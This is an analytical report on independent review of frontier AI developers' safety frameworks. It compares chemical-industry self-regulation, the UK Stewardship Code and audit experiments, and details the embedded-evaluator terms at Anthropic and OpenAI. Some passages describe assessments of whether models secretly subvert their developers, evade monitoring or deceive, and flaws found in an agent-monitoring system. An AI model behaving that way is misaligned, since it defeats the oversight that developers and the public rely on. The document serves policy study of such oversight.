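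The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

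Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because easy definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also credits the old policy with achievements, including better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and the adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months.

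In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts those achievements but says that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse part of the rewrite.

Other critics objected that people had relied on the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the rewrite, concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself, and had urged him to hold it to that.

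Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more troubling reason for abandoning it. In remarks Gallagher quotes, he said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, the pressure is a strong argument against letting a developer judge whether its own models have crossed a threshold, especially when the tests are ambiguous enough to support either answer.

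Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it bound only one company, but concludes that all developers need binding standards. Anthropic's argument about competition explains why it is hard for a company to keep a demanding promise alone, but doesn't justify having encouraged people to treat the promise as firm. Anthropic did publish its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

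A review before sign-up probably wouldn't have prevented any of this. A panel in 2024 would very likely have accepted Anthropic's framework, and less than two years later Anthropic withdrew one of its central promises. If the panel's approval had lapsed with each major revision of the framework, Anthropic would have needed a new review in February 2026. The panel would have had to decide whether a developer may promise less because its rivals do. A panel that reviewed all the leading developers could have asked those rivals for the same promises, which might have weakened Anthropic's reason for the change. In its new policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that independent bodies could start doing so voluntarily.

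## What outside checks changed in other industries

Every AI company in that record signed without an outside check, so nobody can tell from it what a check would have changed. Some other industries offer better comparisons because organisers tightened the rules partway through or researchers deliberately varied them.

### Self-assessment in the chemical industry

The closest precedent for the AI commitments is probably Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme run by American chemical companies. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole industry's reputation because most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

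King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme that had six codes and more than 100 management practices but required no particular results. Members set their own targets, so a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association its findings, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

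King and Lenox could check the results because American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they belong to the programme. They used reports from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated the normal emissions for a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

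Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as expected under adverse selection. Large companies, well-known companies, and companies that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to be members, and all of them had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that joined or left after 1990 looked much like the existing members, so there was no sign of the decline in membership quality that Edelman described for labels that start out with good members.

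Responsible Care members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, according to a model that compares different companies. When King and Lenox used a second model, which measures how each company or plant changed over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the second model can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them better.

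The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also mention that more careful reporting may have made members look dirtier than they were, which would explain part of the pattern.

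Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. Their main concern was that companies choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if the companies that join are those that find pollution hard to reduce, and better than it is if they were going to clean up anyway.

They dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. An earlier draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Pressure from regulators at Dow's New Jersey plant might make the company more likely to join Responsible Care, which would also bring in its Louisiana plant, but it shouldn't directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions. Comparing plants like Louisiana's with similar plants whose owners had less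 reason to join should isolate the effect of the programme. The comparison would fail if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey at the Louisiana plant, and the draft describes statistical tests for that.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out between three and four years of normal progress. King and Lenox had suggested that membership works as a kind of insurance, because a company that can point to the programme when critics complain has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

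The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme, which still relied on self-assessment at the time.

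One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant and is hard to hide, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, self-assessment in AI should work best for failures that are hard to hide and expensive for the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and worst where the developer gains from a faster launch and others bear most of the risk. The severe risks in safety frameworks include both kinds.

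### When certification became compulsory

The trade association eventually agreed that self-assessment wasn't credible enough. It announced compulsory outside certification in 2002 and launched the system in 2005, according to an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditing firms visited headquarters and individual plants.

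This is very nearly an experiment in adding an outside check to an existing commitment. In the published version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They measured how emissions at members' plants changed once certification began, then subtracted the change at non-members' plants over the same years to remove the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as new regulations or a recession. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions.

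*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and again found no significant effect. So the outside check apparently added nothing, whether self-assessment had done badly or fairly well.

People who favour independent review of AI frameworks should take these results seriously, but certification might have made so little difference here for several reasons. The most important is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, not whether its emissions were low. A company with modest goals and excellent paperwork could therefore pass. The White House Accord's audits have the same limitation.

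Government rules had also come to cover most of Responsible Care's original activities, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to the 2013 draft. Non-members had to follow those rules too, which left less for certification to improve. The association announced the change three years before it took effect, so some members may have prepared early, and their improvement would then count in the "before" period. A statistically insignificant result also can't rule out a small benefit.

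Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, and the evidence on that standard is mixed. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic in their review found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study found that certification showed a company was working on its management system but did not correlate with lower emissions.

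King and Lenox had proposed something stronger than certification. They thought a self-regulating industry might need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies and impose penalties. Their example was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities set up to inspect each other's plants. It has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King notes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies of certification don't support this, at least for emissions and accidents, though the association brought in outsiders but introduced few penalties.

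### An investors' code that began to refuse applicants

The UK Stewardship Code has used each of the main ways of checking signatories in turn. It sets out how pension funds, asset managers and their advisers should look after other people's money, for instance by questioning the companies they invest in. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees accounting and corporate governance standards in Britain, introduced it in 2010. Signatories published a statement explaining how they followed the code or why they didn't.

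By 2015 many of these statements were vague. That December the FRC (2015) announced that it would sort signatories into public tiers in July 2016. The tiers came out four months late, in November, but the announcement had already prompted signatories to act. According to the FRC's *Tiering of signatories to the Stewardship Code* (2016), more than 200 of the nearly 300 signatories had contacted it to discuss improving their statements, and the number in the top tier had risen from about 40 at the start of the exercise to more than 120.

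The FRC put 40 asset managers in the bottom tier because their statements were generic and they hadn't tried to improve them. It gave them six months to do better or lose their place on the list. The FRC (2017) reported that about 20 improved and the rest took themselves off the list. It then abolished the bottom tier.

This is encouraging for staged review. The FRC published its criteria and verdicts, set a date and a penalty, and never had to expel anyone, because those who didn't want to improve left first. But the FRC was a regulator with no stake in keeping the list long, and a small asset manager lost fairly little by leaving.

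The improvement was also only in what signatories wrote. Sir John Kingman, who reviewed the FRC for the government in 2018, concluded that the code was ineffective in practice. Fuller (2019) reported that he wanted it to focus on outcomes rather than policy statements, and thought the government should consider abolishing it if that didn't happen. Two years earlier, the FRC had given good grades to the statements covering most of the industry's assets. If a panel graded AI frameworks, companies could easily respond the same way, writing better documents each year and changing little else.

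The FRC responded in 2020 with a new code and a much stricter application process. An organisation now had to send in a report on what it had done over 12 months, and the FRC assessed the report before listing the organisation. In the first round, the FRC (2021) accepted 125 of 189 applicants, or 66%. According to IPE, 88 of 147 asset managers passed, a lower rate than for pension funds and other asset owners. Unsuccessful applicants had commonly skipped some principles or relied on policy statements instead of evidence. The FRC gave each of them feedback and let them reapply within weeks.

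| Date | How organisations got onto the list | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Own statement, which the FRC then graded | Nearly 300 |
| September 2021 | FRC assessment first | 125 |
| March 2022 | FRC assessment first | 199 |
| January 2026 | FRC assessment first | 291 |
| July 2026 | FRC assessment first for newcomers; existing signatories kept their place if they reported | 290 |

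The entry check reduced participation at first. The first list was less than half as long as the one in 2016, partly because the FRC refused 64 applicants and partly because many organisations hadn't applied yet. Some rejected organisations applied again, though defenders of self-assessment would expect them to give up. When the FRC accepted 74 of 105 applicants in the second round, it noted "an encouraging level of applications" from organisations it had previously turned down (FRC, 2022). By January 2026, more than four years after the first list, the number of signatories was about the same as under open sign-up, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026).

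These aren't necessarily the same organisations, and the market for investment services changed in the meantime. Still, this is the best available evidence on what happens when a voluntary commitment starts rejecting applicants, and it counts against the fear that an entry check permanently empties the list.

Asset managers had strong reasons to reapply, though. Regulated firms in Britain must disclose the nature of their commitment to the code or explain their alternative strategy. The FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025) reports that some respondents to its consultation on the next version asked for a gentler transition because of the "commercial sensitivity of signatory status". An AI label has no comparable value yet, so rejected developers might be less eager to reapply.

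The 2020 code also suggests how a review before sign-up could cover conduct. Applicants had to report on a full year of activity, so the FRC could refuse those who had only a policy. An AI panel could do the same by requiring a developer to publish its framework, follow it for a year and then apply. The panel would learn a lot more, but careless developers would spend at least that year without having signed anything.

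The assessment was still a review of documents. Under the current rules in the FRC's *How to apply to become a UK Stewardship Code 2026 signatory*, its staff consider only what the applicant writes in the report. A panel of independent advisers reviews a sample of reports for consistency. Applicants must not call themselves signatories until the FRC has accepted them and published the result. The FRC also dropped a plan to grade successful applicants, according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2022), so clients can see who is on the list but not who barely qualified.

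### The 2026 code

The FRC asks less of signatories in the latest version of the code, which took effect in January 2026. Signatories report their activities and outcomes each year, but need to submit a description of their policies and organisation only every four years. The FRC also merged three principles (engaging with companies, working with other investors and escalating disputes) into one, and replaced detailed reporting expectations with shorter prompts.

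The FRC made these changes partly because signatories complained about the burden. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026) adds that there were doubts about whether the code was getting shareholders to engage more with companies, which made the paperwork harder to justify. It also says the new code substantially downgrades the disclosure of outcomes. If that is right, the FRC has moved some way back from the emphasis on outcomes Kingman asked for.

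The FRC also relaxed the check for a year. Under its *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026*, existing signatories that submitted a renewal during 2026 stayed on the list without an immediate assessment, while newcomers faced the full process. In July, the FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026) announced that 191 organisations met the conditions of the new code. Only six of these were new asset managers, so the total doesn't show how many passed a fresh assessment. About 70% of signatories had shortened their reports, by an average of 20%.

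A grace period is reasonable when the rules change, and the existing signatories had all passed an assessment under the old code. But it gave "signatory" two meanings in 2026, and clients reading the list could tell them apart only if they knew about the transition. AI frameworks and the criteria for judging them will change much more often than an investment code does. If a panel allowed a grace period at every revision, most of the companies on its list could be ones it hadn't assessed recently.

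### Pledges that expire and checks that phase in

The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets against published criteria, has enforced a deadline against famous companies. A company that publicly committed to setting a target had 24 months to submit one for validation. If it missed the deadline, the initiative marked the commitment as removed on its public list. In March 2024 it did this to more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, which had promised long-term net-zero targets.

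An organiser can remove large and prominent members if the rule is clear and someone other than the members applies it. The initiative's rule was also easy to apply, because it only had to check whether a company had submitted a target that passed review, and nobody had to accuse Microsoft of polluting too much. The equivalent at Seoul would have been to remove the companies that had published no framework by February 2025, which would have required no expertise in AI.

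Validation assesses a company's emissions target but not its later emissions, so a company with an approved target can still miss it. This makes validation closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review.

The US defence department has taken the other staged route, requiring companies' own assessments first and outside assessments later. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. For years these contractors had vouched for their own compliance with 110 security requirements, and the department came to doubt that they were telling the truth. Under a timetable adopted in 2025, self-assessments became a condition of some new contracts from 10 November that year. From 10 November 2026, contracts involving more sensitive information were generally due to require a certificate from an outside assessor.

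That is too recent for any evidence on whether security has improved, but the design is still useful. A contractor that meets at least 88 of the 110 requirements can get a conditional certificate, as long as none of the missing ones is among the most important. It then has 180 days to meet the rest. This way, the department doesn't have to refuse a company over a minor gap or let the gap stay open forever. The department can insist on this because it is the customer. A contractor that declines to take part loses the work, whereas an AI developer that declines to sign a voluntary commitment mainly loses some goodwill.

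### Who picks and pays the auditor

An outside check can fail because the outsider has reasons to be lenient. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have an annual environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

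Researchers assigned about half of 473 factories at random to new auditing rules. They chose these factories' auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers revisited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the same readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The remaining factories kept hiring auditors as before.

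Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories under the new rules compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The legal limits and penalties had not changed, but factories now had reason to worry about a bad audit because the regulator could believe it.

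This is much stronger evidence than the chemical industry studies, because the factories that got the new rules were chosen at random. It doesn't show which change made the difference, since the rules combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks. But it shows that the same kind of audit, of the same kind of factory, can be useful or useless depending on the auditor's incentives. It also suggests that lenient auditing may help explain the disappointing results of certification under Responsible Care, though nobody has tested this.

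One obstacle to copying Gujarat's audit system in AI is that auditors there had legal backing. Another is that a lottery needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, while AI has a handful of evaluators with different specialities. Repeat checks are easier to copy. An outsider could rerun a sample of an assessor's model tests, and knowing this might happen would give the assessor a reason to be careful. Proposals to change who pays AI assessors have to address the same conflict of interest.

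TRUSTe's privacy seals show how weak outside checks can mislead people. The company verified little of what websites told it. Edelman checked the certified sites against ratings from an automated service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, and the gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites.

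The comparison is imperfect because the ratings also covered bad behaviour other than privacy breaches. Still, a weak outside check on AI developers could do more harm than open self-assessment, because people discount a company's praise of itself but may take a certificate at face value.

### Results that someone could measure

Researchers could evaluate these programmes because the outcomes were measurable. Chemical plants release pollutants every year, the law requires them to report their emissions, and the harm from substances such as arsenic is not in dispute. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney. Even so, King and Lenox warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible".

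Severe AI risks are much harder to measure. King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one company, and a biological attack with help from an AI model would be far rarer than a chemical leak. A developer whose models have never been used in one may have excellent safeguards, or it may have been lucky, or its models may not yet be capable enough for the safeguards to matter. Researchers would have no equivalent of the emissions data to test whether outside review had reduced the risk.

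Settled criteria can partly make up for the lack of measurable results. An assessor can judge a defence contractor before a foreign government steals anything, using a list of 110 requirements, most of which are specific enough to check. Validators of climate targets can use scientific estimates of how fast emissions must fall. A reviewer deciding whether AI safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no comparable list or scientific estimate to use.

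Some parts of a safety framework, however, can be checked much as a chimney's emissions can. A reviewer can check whether a developer ran a promised test before a launch, whether it restricted access to its model weights, how long it took to report an incident, and whether a second team gets the same score on the same test. The evidence from Gujarat applies fairly directly to these checks, because someone else can find out if an assessor reports the results falsely. It applies much less to whether a developer has set its danger threshold in the right place, because no repeat measurement would settle that.

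## What makes an assessor independent

Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the factories they audited could no longer choose or pay them. AI developers still choose their own assessors, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Few AI assessors are independent in every respect. A nonprofit that refuses a developer's money may still need its permission to publish, while an accounting firm may be free to publish but get much of its income from the developer. Outsiders therefore have to check an assessor's funding, publication rights and other ties to the developer separately.

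| Part of independence | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the assessor, and who approved its staff? |
| Payment | Who pays, and could a harsh report cost the assessor future income? |
| Other ties | Do the assessor or its staff hold shares in the developer, sell it other services, or hope to work there? |
| Scope and access | Who decides what the assessor examines and whom it can interview? |
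| Publication | Who can delay, cut or block the report? |

Letting developers choose their assessors can distort the results even if every assessor is honest. In the invented example, a strict panel wrongly passed 20% of inadequate frameworks. If a developer privately showed an inadequate framework to four equally strict reviewers whose mistakes were independent, it would have a 59% chance of finding at least one who would pass it, and it could then hire that reviewer. Requiring developers to name every assessor they had approached would expose this.

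Payment matters mostly because of future work. Let *V* be the value of the work an assessor hopes to get from a developer, and *d* the chance that a harsh report would lose it. Let *c* be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and *R* what the exposure would cost the assessor. An assessor that cared only about its own interests would be lenient whenever:

*d* × *V* > *c* × *R*

If an honest, harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the assessor $2 million of work, and a lenient one carries a 5% chance of an exposure costing $5 million, the expected loss is $600,000 for honesty and $250,000 for leniency. Guaranteeing the assessor's income would remove the expected loss from honesty. Repeat checks that raised the chance of exposure to 15% would also make honesty the better financial choice, because the expected loss from leniency would rise to $750,000.

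Real assessors presumably care about the truth as well. But *V* can include access as well as money. A nonprofit that studies unreleased models can't do its work if developers stop giving it access, so refusing payment removes only some of the pressure.

An assessor's other ties to a developer can be less visible than a fee. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is to Goodfire's credit, but an assessor that might sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

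The scope of a review and the terms for publishing it determine what an honest assessor can find and tell the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information, then approved what it could disclose. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR as well as the developers knew what had been removed.

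### Distance and access

A developer can't easily influence an assessor it has no dealings with. The Future of Life Institute comes fairly close to this kind of independence with its AI Safety Index, whose latest edition appeared in summer 2026. The companies don't appoint the experts who grade them and can't veto a bad grade. But the experts have to rely on public material and on the companies' answers to a survey.

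One survey answer from the 2025 edition shows how little such a panel can check. The survey asked whether the company had commissioned outside tests of a particular model before release, and who ran them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates, and that it reported their findings "where possible and relevant".

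A grader could read the findings OpenAI had published but could not see any it had left out. The institute is also a campaign group, so it is independent of the companies but not neutral about them.

An assessor working inside a company can compare its answers with the original test results, but only on terms the company accepts. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They had escorts on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises.

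OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators still found weaknesses that nobody could have found by reading OpenAI's published documents.

Developers have some good reasons to be careful with outside evaluators. CNA reports that they fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, and METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Close contact can also affect an evaluator's judgment. After months in the same office as a company's risk team, an evaluator may come to see problems as the team does, or may not want to embarrass people they like.

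Assessors have to give up distance from developers to get access, largely because developers grant access voluntarily. A bank examiner can be both distant and well informed because the law obliges the bank to cooperate. Without such a law, AI assessors who have access and those who have distance could at least help each other. For instance, an evaluator inside OpenAI could confirm the company's survey answers, and a panel that OpenAI didn't choose could then grade them.

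### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the arrangement under which six METR employees work inside the company. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly dispute | None |
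| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic's employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share details when they matter enough. The METR team cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

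METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The fixed categories are probably the best part of these terms. If METR found that Anthropic had skipped a promised test, Anthropic might be able to remove a technical detail about the model's architecture, but it would have a hard time fitting the missed test into a category meant for trade secrets. METR could complain if Anthropic tried.

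Anthropic seems to have compromised somewhat to reach these terms. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to CNA. The day before the announcement, METR had called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

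In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. They also need enough access and the freedom to publish, Infobae reports. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, doesn't yet have that freedom. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

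The financial requirement is a problem for another evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

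Accenture is large enough that it may not depend financially on any one client. But it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains when they trust the products. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat some of its evaluations, though it doesn't make them dishonest.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. For example, Anthropic picked METR, whereas a bank doesn't pick its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, but considers it a pilot.

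John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told the same magazine that it was "the best news I've seen all week". Both men come from an industry that sells security testing and audits, so they could benefit if AI companies hired more outsiders. Krell's point about workload is still easy to accept, since six people can read only a limited amount.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. It gave each of the four assessors a different task, and the terms also differ.

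Apollo Research will examine the broadest question, which is whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz reports that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess.

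METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

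Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. There is nothing wrong with that, but a specialist who helps a developer debug its models isn't really an independent assessor of that developer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the terms under which any assessor works. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

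| Part of independence | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded employee |
| Payment | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Other ties | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts of interest |
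| Scope and access | Similar to risk staff, with three named exceptions | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow, predefined categories | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide the most important findings. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, it could tell the company but not the public. Internal models can do harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

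Transluce has some protection. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. At least one group with authority over the company would therefore learn about a bad result, though the public would have to trust that group to act.

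Comparing these terms only with METR's at Anthropic is slightly unfair to OpenAI. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything, while Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI's terms have also improved since the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions.

### Interviews and attestation

OpenAI controls interviews more tightly than Anthropic does. Apollo can speak with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

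Apollo also can't publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Say an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and, if it found one, publish that. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

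A decent reason for attestation is that employees sometimes guess or misremember, and a company should be able to correct them. But the rule gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that written records are least likely to contain, such as an employee's impression that managers were rushing a launch. OpenAI would rarely attest to such an impression, which Apollo could rarely prove.

The two rules also work badly together. An unapproved employee who wants to report a problem knows that Apollo must tell OpenAI before it can discuss the problem properly with the employee. Most people would probably stay quiet, so Apollo might never learn of a statement to ask OpenAI about.

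OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact parts of its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each reason is legitimate, but together they could cover much of what a developer does.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure. In September, OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is normal in computer security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw that criminals could use. A delay makes less sense when assessors find that a company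 skipped a test, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Critics say the November arrangement falls well short of this, and Transluce says its own access under the arrangement "is not comparable" to that of an employee.

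Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors really seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would struggle to do much of their job.

Mother Jones adds that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. It discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The complaint about different terms is weaker, since an assessor studying training needs different records from one studying monitoring. But different rules on interviews and publication are harder to justify, and they make the eventual reports hard to compare.

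OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

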